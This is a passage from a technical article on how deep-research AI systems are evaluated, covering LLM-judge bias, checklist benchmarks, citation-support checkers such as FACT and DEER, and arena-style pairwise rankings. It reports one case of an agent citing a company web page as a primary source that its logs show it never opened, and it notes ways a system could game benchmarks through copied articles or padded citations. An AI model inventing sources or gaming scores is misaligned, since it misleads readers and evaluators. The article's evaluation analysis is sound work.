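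Direct tests of self-preference also give mixed results. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* and found that a more capable judge wasn't reliably less biased, so developers can't count on a better judge to solve the problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports that the measured bias drops substantially against a better baseline, which suggests that earlier studies had counted some ordinary grading mistakes as favouritism.

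Checkable instructions may also reduce self-preference. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four models revise text to meet such instructions and found that the models showed little or no preference for their own writing. A checklist item such as "states the year of each price" is similarly checkable, whereas "connects the trials into a clear argument" depends more on the grader's taste. However, the study tested revision, so its result may not apply to grading.

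Anthropic isolated one part of the problem by having its models grade records of bad behaviour, telling them sometimes that the author was Claude and sometimes that it was another company's model. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10, which is far smaller than the 20-point gaps between judges on DRACO. But the test used records of misconduct rather than research reports, and a different model from the one that grades DRACO. It also wouldn't detect a judge that favours its own writing style when the author isn't named.

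A judge can also be impartial and still miss mistakes. Many tests of judges check only whether they prefer the better of two complete answers. SciArena, for example, uses researchers' votes to decide which answer is better. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) describes a more specific test, which shows judges controlled failures in an agent's work. An agent can go wrong when searching, using tools, selecting evidence or combining it, and a judge that usually picks the better report may still miss one of these failures in a lengthy run. Using a checklist to improve a system requires a judge that grades individual items correctly.

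### DeepResearch Bench II: items from expert articles

Experts need a lot of time to write checklists from scratch. To save time on its second benchmark, the DeepResearch Bench team automatically extracted checklist items from articles that experts had already written. The team then revised the items by hand, with more than 400 hours of expert review. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, the benchmark has 132 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and 9,430 yes-or-no items covering information recall, analysis and presentation.

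That makes about 71 items per task, almost twice as many as in DRACO. It also means the experts averaged only about two and a half minutes per item, which is enough to catch unclear wording but hardly enough to research whether the item is correct.

Each article contains what a human author thought belonged in it, unlike the Gemini reports used in the first DeepResearch Bench. But the author was writing for readers, not setting requirements for other reports on the subject. A report could reach the same conclusion from different evidence and still fail many of the recall items.

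The score for a task is the share of items that the report passes. This avoids arguments about how to weight the items, but a topic with more items still counts for more. If an article about buses contains ten figures on chargers and one on winter range, chargers count ten times as much as range.

The official procedure keeps the checklist items and the source article out of the agent's instructions, but that alone doesn't stop an agent from finding the article through a web search and copying much of the content needed to satisfy them.

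### Errors and insights that are not on the list

DRACO's largest dimension is called factual accuracy, but it mostly measures whether a report includes expected facts. Of the 20.5 accuracy items in an average task, 20.1 reward a report for including a particular correct statement, and 0.4 penalise a particular false one. A report could include every expected fact, add ten false claims that no item covers, and still get full marks for accuracy. ClaimProbe, a method that checks a report's claims one by one, has shown that reports with good rubric scores can contain factual errors.

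Experts can add a general item, such as DRACO's example penalty "includes unsupported claims". To apply it properly, the judge would have to check every claim in the report. In ResearchRubrics, the judge receives only the task, the report and the item, not the pages the report cites. It can detect that a claim has no citation or conflicts with something the model learned in training, but it can't check whether the cited page contains the claim.

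Checklists also miss good points that nobody listed. Suppose the planner's report includes the news that a nearby city cancelled its hydrogen order last month because of breakdowns in the cold. This might be the most useful sentence in the report, but an expert writing the checklist in the spring could not have known about it. The report would get no credit for it, while a competing report would gain a point for including the missing summary table.

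A longer list reduces the number of omissions. *DRBench Pro* (2026) uses 44,102 items built from Wikipedia to measure how much of a subject a report covers, and the best agent reached 57%. But a list taken from an encyclopedia is limited to what has already been written down. It also rewards reports for including as much as possible, when the planner may need only the five facts needed to choose between battery and hydrogen.

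## FACT, DEER and ClaimProbe: checking whether sources support the claims

FACT, the citation test in DeepResearch Bench, checks each cited statement against the cited page, which a rubric judge like the one in ResearchRubrics never opens. DEER (2026) also checks some claims without citations, and ClaimProbe (2026) also looks for facts that a report leaves out.

### Five ways for sourcing to fail

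All of these invented sentences could appear in the planner's report on buses:

| Failure | Example sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dead or invented link | "One city's trial cut fuel costs by 40% [1]." | Link 1 leads to no page, and perhaps never did |
| No support | "The buses ran 300 km in hard frost [2]." | Page 2 gives 300 km at 20 °C |
| Unreliable source | "Hydrogen buses never fail in the cold [3]." | Page 3 contains the claim, but it is a manufacturer's advertisement |
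| Uncited claim | "Most cities regret buying hydrogen buses." | The report gives no source |
| Missing fact | "A hydrogen bus costs 20% more than a battery bus [4]." | The figure is right, but the report omits the cost of a filling station |

A program can find a dead link by trying to open it, but detecting a missing fact is much harder because the program needs information about what the report should have contained.

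Scores also depend on which claims are counted. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) separates citation faithfulness (the share of cited claims that their sources support) from claim groundedness (the share of all claims that outside evidence can verify). A report with 10 well-cited claims and 90 made-up claims without citations would score 100% for faithfulness and 10% for groundedness.

### How FACT works

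FACT measures only the cited claims, in four steps:

1. An automated judge extracts each cited statement from the report, along with the address of the page it cites.
2. If several statements with the same address express exactly the same fact, the judge keeps one of them.
3. A program fetches the text of each cited page.
4. The judge decides whether the text contains enough evidence for the statement. The only verdicts are "support" and "not support".

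Suppose the planner's report gives a winter range in its summary and again in a table, citing the same transit agency both times. FACT counts that as one citation. But if the report cites three newspapers for the price of a bus, FACT counts three citations, even if all three copied the same press release. A system can therefore raise its total by adding links to a fact it has already supported.

A two-way verdict is also awkward when a sentence needs two pages to support it. If one page gives the price of a battery bus and the other that of a hydrogen bus, neither is enough to support a sentence comparing the prices, and FACT may fail both. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) instead gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none, so each page would get 0.

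Du and colleagues calculate two results from the verdicts. If the report on task *t* has *U*ₜ different citations and the judge finds support for *S*ₜ of them, then over *T* tasks

citation accuracy = (1/*T*) × sum of all *S*ₜ/*U*ₜ

effective citations = (1/*T*) × sum of all *S*ₜ

Citation accuracy is the average share of a report's citations that support the claims they are attached to, and effective citations is the average number that do. A report with no citations gets an accuracy of zero.

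### The 2025 scores

The last column of this table estimates the number of unsupported citations in each report. Dividing effective citations by citation accuracy gives a rough total, and subtracting the effective citations leaves the unsupported ones. For Gemini, the total is about 136.6 (111.21 / 0.8144), so about 25 citations are unsupported.

| System in spring 2025 | Citation accuracy | Effective citations | Estimated unsupported citations per report |
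|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.44% | 111.21 | 25 |
| OpenAI deep research | 77.96% | 40.79 | 12 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.24% | 31.26 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.59% | 8.15 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ordinary web search | 93.68% | 32.48 | 2 |

Of the four deep-research products, Gemini has by far the highest number of effective citations, and Perplexity has the highest citation accuracy. Gemini's reports had between three and four times as many supported citations as Perplexity's, but also about seven times as many unsupported ones. A planner might reasonably prefer Gemini for finding leads to follow up, but would be better off with Perplexity if the report had to go to the city council that afternoon.

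Neither number is enough by itself, because adding bad citations never lowers the count of effective ones, and a report whose only citation is good has perfect accuracy. Grok was slightly more accurate than Gemini, but its reports averaged only eight supported citations. Claude with ordinary search beat Perplexity's research product on both measures, so more searching didn't guarantee better citations.

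The estimates in the last column treat the two averages as if they came from a single report, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a system writes one report with ten citations, all supported, and another with 190 citations, of which 100 are supported. Its citation accuracy averages 76% and its effective citations average 55, so the formula gives about 17 unsupported citations per report. The true average is 45. The estimate of 25 for Gemini is too low if its longest reports were also its least accurate.

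The judge's own mistakes matter less. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model than RACE's judge, and compared its verdicts with people's on 100 citations. It agreed with 96% of the "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. So if the true accuracy is *a*, the measured accuracy should be about

0.96*a* + 0.08(1 − *a*)

Solving for *a* raises Perplexity's 90% to 93% and Gemini's 81% to 83%, so the judge probably slightly understated the gap between them. The correction is rough because the 92% is based on only some of the 100 citations, perhaps 23 out of 25.

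A later test produced much lower scores. The Decoder reports that when a team at the phone maker Oppo used FACT on 13 research agents, OpenAI's o3 deep research had the best citation accuracy, at 65.98%. In the original test, OpenAI was the least accurate of the four deep-research products. Different tasks may account for much of the change, so FACT scores are safer to compare within a single test.

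### DeepTRACE's audit of commercial products

FACT compares a statement only with the page it cites. In a 2025 audit of AI search engines and deep-research products, Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, drew up two grids for each answer. One records which sources each statement cites, and the other records which sources contain the evidence for it. Laid over each other, the grids for an invented bus report might look like this:

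| Statement | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Winter range is 190 km | Cited, supports | |
| A charger costs €300,000 | Cited | Supports |
| One bus in ten broke down | | |

One of the two citations supports its claim, so citation accuracy is 50%. The report's source list includes the right page for the charger price, but the citation points to a different one. The breakdown figure has no source. FACT would fail the charger citation without detecting that the right page was on the list, and it wouldn't check the breakdown figure.

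*DeepTRACE* turns problems that users had identified into eight measures of the text, sources and citations. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the products, and many statements had no support in any listed source. The audit covered models such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so its results are now out of date.

### Invented references

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents a more deceptive failure. An agent running on MiniMax M3 had to compare how much rating agencies disagree about companies' environmental and social records. Its report cited a page on Volkswagen's website as the "primary source" for six ratings. According to its logs, the agent never opened that address. It tried two similar addresses, one 15 times and the other 10 times, and every attempt failed. The ratings may have come from search results or from the model's memory.

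The error was important because Volkswagen had the widest disagreement in the data, and the report's main conclusion relied on it. A reader probably wouldn't suspect the link, since it looked like a plausible address on the company's own site. Without the logs, a tester who opened it and found no page would have to guess whether the reference was invented or the site had moved the page. This is one case, so it doesn't show how common invented references are.

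*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) at least keeps these problems separate. Its software extracts citations by parsing the report's formatting, so the same report always yields the same list, whereas a language model's list might vary. The software then retrieves each cited page and checks whether it is accessible, is relevant, and supports the facts attributed to it. A low access score suggests dead or invented links, while a low factual-support score suggests careless reading or writing.

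### How DEER finds a source for uncited claims

Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so checking only the cited statements can miss much of a report. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to check the rest too. The benchmark has 50 tasks in 13 fields. Experts made each task by turning a question from Humanity's Last Exam into a request for a report, and also wrote guidance on what a good report should contain.

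DEER gives each report a mark out of ten on seven dimensions. An automated judge assigns five of them, using the expert guidance and a fixed list of 101 items. The other two, information integrity and information sufficiency, come from checking individual claims. A model first extracts the claims and sorts them into six types:

| Type | Kind of claim | What DEER does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has a citation | Checks the cited page |
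| B and C | Has no citation, but its source is elsewhere in the report | Finds the source and checks it |
| D and E | Needs no further verification, such as a sentence introducing a section | Skips it |
| F | Has no source that DEER can find | Labels it unverifiable |

To find the source of an uncited claim, a model looks for earlier sentences on which the claim depends for its meaning. If *C*(*s*) is the set of pages that sentence *s* cites, and *R*(*s*) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, DEER checks *s* against

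*V*(*s*) = *C*(*s*) ∪ all *C*(*r*) for *r* in *R*(*s*)

An example in the ICML 2026 slides for *DEER* begins with a cited sentence about highly efficient solar cells. The next sentence attributes the improvement to layers of different semiconductors. It has no citation of its own, so it inherits the earlier one, but the checker still has to find support for it on the cited page. A third sentence makes the unrelated claim that the panels can withstand Category 4 hurricanes. No earlier sentence links this claim to a source, so *DEER* classifies it as type F.

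The hurricane claim is the one a buyer would most want to verify, but DEER doesn't investigate whether it is true. DEER checks an uncited claim only if a source for it appears somewhere in the same report. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) instead searches the web for evidence. That can expose a false claim that has no source, but a true unsourced claim can pass even though the report gives the reader no way to check it.

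Sorting the claims is also DEER's least reliable step. With the settings Han and colleagues recommend for large tests, extraction found 91% of the claims people had identified, and checking claims against pages reached an F1 of 92%. Sorting reached only 68%. If the model mislabels a type B claim as type F, DEER never checks it. A complete evaluation costs about $0.50 to $1.00 per report, which may explain why the researchers accept these errors.

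### DEER's results

These are the scores from the ICML slides, out of ten:

| System | Information integrity | Information sufficiency | Average of all seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with ordinary search | 5.57 | 6.17 | 6.62 |
| OpenAI deep research | 6.97 | 6.89 | 6.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 5.90 | 7.61 | 6.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with ordinary search | 6.92 | 7.62 | 6.41 |
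| Qwen3-235B deep research | 6.44 | 7.90 | 6.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 deep research | 5.96 | 5.66 | 5.98 |
| GPT-5.2 without search | 2.11 | 4.16 | 5.89 |

GPT-5.2 with ordinary search has the highest average in the table, even though its information integrity is worse than that of every deep-research system. Its strong marks for analysis and style made up for its weak sourcing.

Claude did better on both information measures with ordinary search than as a deep-research system, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done well with ordinary search on FACT. The models are no longer current, and 50 tasks are too few for small differences to be reliable. The model called GPT-5.2 here appears as GPT-5 in the March 2026 version, with identical sufficiency scores in all three set-ups, so one of the two names is probably wrong.

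Han and colleagues also had experts grade 45 reports, with two experts per report. Automated judges that gave a single overall mark agreed with the experts on 66% of pairs. Agreement rose to 78% when the judges used the 101 items, and to 84% when they also had the guidance for each task, slightly above the 79% agreement between experts. The guidance evidently helps judges notice what a specialist would notice. But this comparison tested the marks for report quality, so it doesn't show that experts would agree with DEER's information scores.

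### ClaimProbe and the missing facts

Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, introduces ClaimProbe, which splits a report into claims and compares them with the material the system retrieved. It has four measures:

- **Hallucination:** claims with no basis in the retrieved material.
- **Misattribution:** claims credited to the wrong source.
- **Citation hygiene:** how carefully the report cites its sources.
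- **Necessary-fact recall:** how many of the facts needed for the answer appear in the report.

A claim counts as a hallucination here if no retrieved page contains it, even if the model correctly remembers it from training. That is sensible in a test of sourcing, but it means that a hallucinated claim isn't always false.

Wu found that strong systems could omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stayed the same. For example, a new version of the bus report that cites the wrong trial for its winter range can still meet the rubric item "gives a winter range measured in service".

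Other evidence suggests that rubrics aren't quite so insensitive. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) took reports on 750 requests and changed three to five facts in each, such as a name or a date. Rubrics that a model wrote from the request alone failed to score the original above the altered copy in 13% of pairs. Rubrics built from specific evidence failed in 6%. But this was an easy test, because the two versions were otherwise the same and even a tiny difference in score was enough. Between two reports by different systems, better prose or wider coverage could easily hide the effect of a few wrong facts.

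Supplying missing evidence can also raise rubric scores. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), researchers had two agents' reports revised without new searches, which raised the scores by 0.4 and 1.1 points. When the reviser also received evidence from an automatic audit, the gains were 4.4 points for one agent and 12.0 for the other. Rubric scores therefore don't always stay stable, although the danger that they will is real.

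### Replacing only the writer

Wu also built ClaimWriter, a replacement for the last stage of a research system. It extracts facts from the sources, arranges them under an outline based on the user's request, and drafts each section from claims that are still linked to their sources. When Wu swapped it into three existing systems and changed nothing else, hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and necessary-fact recall rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7.

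If 20% of a report's claims were hallucinated before the change, about 4–8% would be afterwards. More careful writing could therefore avoid roughly 60–80% of hallucinated claims without any more searching. The rise in recall suggests that the systems had also found useful facts and left them out.

Overall report quality stayed about the same despite the large fall in hallucination. This counts in ClaimWriter's favor but casts doubt on the quality measure, because such a fall should count as an improvement. However, Wu designed both the audit and the writer, and a writer that works from source-linked claims is well suited to an audit that checks claims against sources. An independent test, perhaps with FACT or DEER, would be more convincing.

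Two other tests help locate the stage at which a report goes wrong. *DRBench Pro* measures coverage first in the pages an agent retrieves and then in its report. It used 24 tasks and seven models for this analysis. If a fact such as the cost of a filling station is in the retrieved pages but not in the report, the developer should improve how the agent writes. If the fact is in neither, the developer should improve how it searches.

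*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines the information that agents inside a system pass to one another. For each sentence an agent writes, a model checks whether the information from earlier agents fully supports it. If not, the sentence counts as a hallucination. Otherwise, the model removes every passage without a citation and checks whether the cited passages still support the sentence. If they don't, the agent was faithful to what it read, but a reader can't verify the sentence from its citations. The method requires access to the messages between agents, so the study used three open systems.

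### What automatic checks get wrong

An automatic check can fail a good citation. If a newspaper article is behind a paywall, the checker may receive a login page and find no support there. *CompareDR* (2026) allows for this with four verdicts: supported, partly supported, contradicted, and not enough material. It also tells the judge that failing to obtain a page is not a factual error. FACT has only two verdicts, so it can't make this distinction. It is better to report inaccessible pages as a separate number than to exclude them, because excluding them would let a system improve its score by citing pages that nobody can open.

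Web pages also change after the run. EverydayBench's scores for identical outputs fell by more than seven points in a month for this reason, and any check that fetches pages later has the same weakness. Checking against copies saved on the day of the run would solve most of this problem.

The checker sometimes misses evidence that is on the page, especially in a long document. Han and colleagues tested a cheaper version of DEER's check that gave the model only selected passages. This cut the cost from $3.46 to $0.95 per 1,000 claims but lowered F1 from 92% to 87%, presumably because some of the omitted passages contained the support.

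Passing an unsupported claim is more dangerous than rejecting a supported one, because nobody has a reason to look at a citation that passed. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a generated report that said a drug trial had found an increase when it had found a decrease. FActScore, an older automatic measure of factual support, gave the claim a perfect 1.00 because the report had reused the source's numbers. It gave 0.00 to a correct claim about a rise from 2.77 to 5.76, because the source gave the numbers without saying in words that they had risen. A stronger judge would probably get both claims right, but tests of a checker should include reversed claims to make sure.

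Some checkers also accept claims without going back to a page. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, describes a check that first compares each claim with the sources cited in the same paragraph. If those neither support nor contradict the claim, a judge tests whether it follows from claims that have already passed. DEER's method is stricter because it returns to the cited page, whereas mistakes can accumulate in Thomson's. If each earlier verdict is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a claim that relies on two verdicts has only an 81% chance that both are right.

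A support check cannot catch a false source that the report cites faithfully, such as the manufacturer's advertisement. Catching it requires checking the fact itself, which is hard even for people. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts working without help judged claims from research reports correctly only 60.8% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after several rounds of reviewing existing verdicts and the reasons for them. DeepFact's automatic checker reached 83.4%. One expert's first impression is therefore a rather poor standard for validating a checker.

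### From the claim to a reliable source

In their August 2026 survey of autonomous research agents, Ding and colleagues argue that verifying these systems' claims is now harder than obtaining their code. *DREAM* (2026) similarly argues that evaluations of deep research are good at assessing fluency and citation matching but miss deeper faults. Despite these criticisms, some benchmarks may still check the whole chain from a claim to a reliable source.

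DEER extracts claims, recovers some missing citations, checks whether the cited pages support the claims, and scores the references for reliability and diversity. It also gives the judge guidance on which facts an expert would expect. It does not investigate type F claims or trace where a cited page got its information, so five newspapers that repeat one press release may look like five separate sources.

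*HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) tests a report's reasoning from its sources, which FACT does not measure. Each task has a graph that connects pieces of evidence to intermediate claims. One score depends on whether the report cites each piece of evidence, and another on whether it includes each intermediate claim with proper support. However, the graph is made before the report, so a system that reaches the same conclusion through different evidence may lose marks.

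*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that developers build the chain into the report by linking every key claim to the specific evidence for it and clearly showing contradictions. It also proposes measuring how much effort a person needs to check a claim. This is useful because a link to a 200-page document helps the planner much less than a link to the right table. But the paper proposes a standard, so it doesn't yet show how current products would score.

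Even if every claim had a reliable source, the report could mislead through its choice of sources. Suppose an agent first opens a page about a successful hydrogen trial, searches for more like it, and stops before it finds the cities that gave up on hydrogen. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) treats the pages an agent reads as a biased sample of those available. Its method predicts which conclusion each available page favours, then corrects the average of these predictions using the recorded probability that the agent would open each page. Testing the planner's report this way would require a list of the pages the agent could have read and its probability of opening each one, and ChatGPT's activity history contains neither.

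## Deep Research Comparator and DR-Arena: ranking systems by pairwise comparison

Checking a report's claims can show that it is well sourced, but not that the transport planner would prefer it to another report. In an arena, a user submits a request, two anonymous systems answer it, and the user votes for the answer they prefer before learning which system wrote each one. Chatbot Arena, a public website, popularized this method for ordinary chatbots.

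Voters don't need a reference report or checklist, so they can reward a useful point that no expert listed. But a vote alone doesn't show why the voter preferred a report, and a voter who likes tables may choose the report with more of them.

### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, gives each system a positive strength *p*. The chance that a voter prefers system 1 to system 2 is

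P(1 beats 2) = *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

A system with a strength of 3 should therefore win three votes out of four against a system with a strength of 1. Arenas usually convert strengths to the scale that chess players use, where a rating is *R* = 400 log₁₀ *p* plus a constant. The formula then becomes

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 points means winning about 91%.

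Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with logistic regression and counts a tie as half a win for each side. Unlike chess ratings, which are updated as games are played, these ratings don't depend on the order of the votes. They can also be used to compare two systems that were never paired, if both faced the same opponents.

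The model assumes that one number describes each system, so if voters prefer A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C by a larger margin. Real preferences don't always work this way, because A may be strong on the points where B is weak.

### Deep Research Comparator: three agents and 17 voters

*Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a platform from Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon that applies the arena method to whole research reports. Users watch two agents work side by side and vote on the finished reports. They can also approve or disapprove of each step the agents took and any passage they highlight in a report.

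In a trial, 17 students and industry researchers voted on reports for 176 queries. The reports came from Perplexity Deep Research, the open-source GPT Researcher, and a simple baseline agent that the study's team had built on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Agent | Rating from votes on reports | Approval of steps | Approval of passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | 1135 | 74.7% | 88.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 1087 | 90.7% | 90.4% |
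| Baseline agent | 1000 (fixed) | 90.3% | 78.9% |

The passage rates come from the paper's raw counts. The headings for steps and passages in those counts appear to be swapped, because the counts match the published totals and step rates only when the headings are switched.

GPT Researcher ranked first for its reports but had by far the lowest approval for its steps. The researchers attribute this to how it displays its work. It runs several agents in parallel, so its progress messages appear in a loose order and often contain little detail, while the baseline agent shows its reasoning and actions in full. The approval rate therefore depends at least as much on how well an agent presents its steps as on how well it chooses them.

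The agents also had different search tools. GPT Researcher used a commercial search service, while the baseline agent searched ClueWeb22, a saved collection of web pages. Some of the difference between their reports may come from the search tools rather than the agents.

The researchers report that an automated judge ranked the three agents in the same order as the voters. This is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because three agents can be ranked in only six ways. The judge also gave the agents nearly identical marks for clarity, at 89.8, 89.5 and 89.4 out of 100.

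Agreement among the voters was low. The researchers gave them four fixed questions, including one about golf properties in Spain and one about anime fans' digital devices. Nearly everyone preferred GPT Researcher to Perplexity, and on three of the four questions most people preferred Perplexity to the baseline agent. GPT Researcher should therefore have beaten the baseline easily, and the overall ratings imply a 69% win rate. Instead, the voters split evenly on three questions and 60–40 on the fourth.

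The percentages suggest that only a handful of people voted on each pair, so the inconsistency may be due to chance. The trial's voting page also had no button for a tie, so people who saw no difference had to pick a winner. Probably few of these voters needed a report on Spanish golf properties, and someone who did might have had a firmer opinion.

### How many votes a ranking needs

GPT Researcher's lead of 48 points over Perplexity means an expected win rate of 57%. To tell that from a coin toss, the 95% interval around the result has to exclude 50%. The half-width of the interval on *n* votes is about 1.96 × 0.5/√*n*, so

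*n* = (0.98 / 0.07)² = 196

Even 200 votes would be enough only about half the time, because the share of votes in a sample will fall below 57% as often as above it. Getting an 80% chance of detecting the lead takes about 400 votes. The requirement rises steeply as the gap narrows:

| Rating gap | Expected win rate | Votes for a 95% interval that excludes 50% | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting the gap |
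|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 | 100 |
| 48 | 56.9% | 200 | 400 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 750 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 4 | 50.6% | 29,000 | 59,000 |

The 176 queries in *Deep Research Comparator* give about 59 votes for each pair of agents, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The Bradley–Terry model can also use the two agents' results against the baseline, which adds the equivalent of roughly 30 votes, but the total is still less than half of 200 votes. So the trial can't establish that GPT Researcher wrote better reports than Perplexity, though GPT Researcher's 135-point lead over the baseline is better supported.

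These calculations also treat every vote as independent. When 17 people cast all the votes, one person's taste can affect ten or more of them, so more votes are needed than the calculations indicate. The votes should also be spread evenly across models. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a test where Bradley–Terry ratings were accurate only when each model had about as many comparisons as the others. New models rarely have as many as older ones. For example, on SciArena's leaderboard in January 2026, Llama 4 Scout had 2,112 comparisons and GPT-5.1 had 200.

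Large public arenas can collect enough votes because their answers are short. A February 2026 snapshot of Search Arena, from Arena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, contains 247,944 votes on 22 models. A model with about 3,600 votes has a margin of ±10 points, and one with about 45,000 has ±4. Reports take much longer to read. If comparing two takes half an hour, 400 votes on one pair of products would take 200 hours.

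That may be why no large arena for research reports exists yet. As of November 2026, Arena (2026) had leaderboards for search and for agents, but none for deep research. One of the closest equivalents is *DSArena* (2026), which collects blind votes on complete reports written by data-science agents and asks voters for their reasons.

### How length and citations move votes

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 votes from the arena's first seven weeks. Voters compared 13 models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI, nearly all with web search. None of the models were deep-research products, and most answers were a few hundred words long.

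SciArena's voters were researchers comparing answers to questions about scientific literature, and the first 102 had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. Both models in a comparison received the same 30 excerpts from papers, so a model could win only by using them better. SciArena therefore isolates writing better than Search Arena does, but it doesn't test search.

To measure how features of the answers influenced votes, both groups of researchers added those features to the Bradley–Terry model. The chance of winning then depends on the difference in strength between the two systems plus a coefficient multiplied by the difference in a feature such as length. A positive coefficient means voters tended to choose the answer with more of that feature.

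| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

In Search Arena, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise evenly matched rival, on the researchers' normalised scale, would have a 58% chance of winning. That advantage is equivalent to about 58 rating points, more than GPT Researcher's lead over Perplexity. The effect was about half as large for questions that asked for a single fact.

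The citation results are more worrying, because Search Arena's voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with supporting ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect on the votes. SciArena's voters did penalise bad citations, and the number of citations hardly affected their votes.

Expertise is probably part of the explanation. But SciArena also removed bold text and bullet points from the answers and drew every citation from scientific papers, so researchers voting on ordinary web answers might be easier to impress. Both analyses are correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress about theirs, so longer answers may win partly because they contain more useful information.

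Automated judges predicted SciArena's votes poorly. The best judge, o3, picked the same answer as the voter 65.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A second expert from the same field agreed with the first voter 82% of the time, and voters who saw the same pair again after at least two weeks repeated their choice 94% of the time. Most of the disagreement between experts therefore seems to come from lasting differences in taste rather than careless voting. The judges date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

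In Search Arena, three experts agreed with the original users on 68% of a sample of 100 votes, excluding ties. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who wrote a request knows what they wanted from it. An expert who knows more about buses than the planner may still disagree with the planner's vote because they know less about the planner's city.

### Voting without opening the sources

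Without opening a link, a voter can judge whether a report answers the request, is easy to follow, or leaves out something the voter already knows about. But the voter has to open the cited page to check whether it contains the winter range that the report attributes to it.

Checking a report's citations takes far longer than voting on it. Gemini's reports in the 2025 FACT test had roughly 137 citations each, so checking one report at a minute per citation would take more than two hours. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required its 16 annotators to read both reports in full before choosing. That rule is sensible, but even a careful reading of a report won't reveal that a plausible figure is missing from the cited source.

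Arena acknowledged the problem in July 2026 and began checking claims itself. Its software had extracted more than 700,000 claims from about 40,000 Search Arena comparisons, and search agents estimated the probability that each was true. About 89% of the claims were true. The average answer contained nearly ten claims, about one of them false. Models people preferred tended to be only slightly more factual.

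Arena now offers an optional ranking that combines the two signals. In each comparison it checks, the answer whose claims have the higher average probability of being true wins a second, factual contest, and wins by more if the gap is larger. An answer with no checkable claims doesn't lose for that reason. The software fits one set of ratings to both kinds of result, giving the factual contests a weight of 25%. As the factual weight rises, OpenAI's models move up or hold steady, while Anthropic's and Google's move down or hold steady.

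This is a good remedy for short answers, though it depends on the checkers being right. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* calls the checkers "very pedantic". For research reports, I would treat a vote as evidence of what readers like and use a separate citation check for the rest.

### DR-Arena: an examiner in place of voters

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DR-Arena*, replace the voters with Gemini 3 Pro, which they call the examiner. A match works like this:

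1. The examiner picks a topic from Google Trends, finds a web page with many links, and saves the page and some of those it links to.
2. It writes a question that hides the name of the thing to find and asks for details from several related pages. It also writes a checklist of correct answers.
3. Two systems answer, within a word limit. The examiner compares the answers with the checklist and then with each other, and gives the winner one or two points.
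4. If one system lost because it identified the wrong thing, the next question needs a longer chain of reasoning. If it missed details, the next question asks for more of them. If both did well, the next question is harder in both ways, and if both did badly, it is easier.
5. The match ends when one system leads by two points or reaches the limit on rounds.

One question describes a gymnastics organisation near New York with three kinds of team, one of which bars its members from other activities. The system has to name the organisation and that team's programme, then list all seven cities where the organisation has gyms. This task is much more like those in BrowseComp or DeepSearchQA than the planner's request. But the examiner writes new questions from current pages, so systems are less likely to have seen the answers in training.

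The examiner's verdicts seem fairly reliable. Two experts audited 30 matches and agreed closely with the verdicts (κ = 0.91). When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 rejudged a sample of matches, their verdicts matched Gemini's 93% and 89% of the time, so bias towards Google's model is unlikely to explain much of the outcome. But the experts also found that about one checklist in nine was factually incorrect.

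### The 0.94 correlation with Search Arena

The main evidence for DR-Arena is that it ranked six systems in almost the same order as Search Arena's voters did. The table also includes a later ranking of the same six systems from iNLP Lab's *Leaderboard*, which covers 15 models and 1,303 matches.

| System | Search Arena rating, December 2025 | Search Arena rank | DR-Arena rank in the paper | DR-Arena rank on the later leaderboard |
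|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1201 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1142 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| o3 | 1139 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 1138 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
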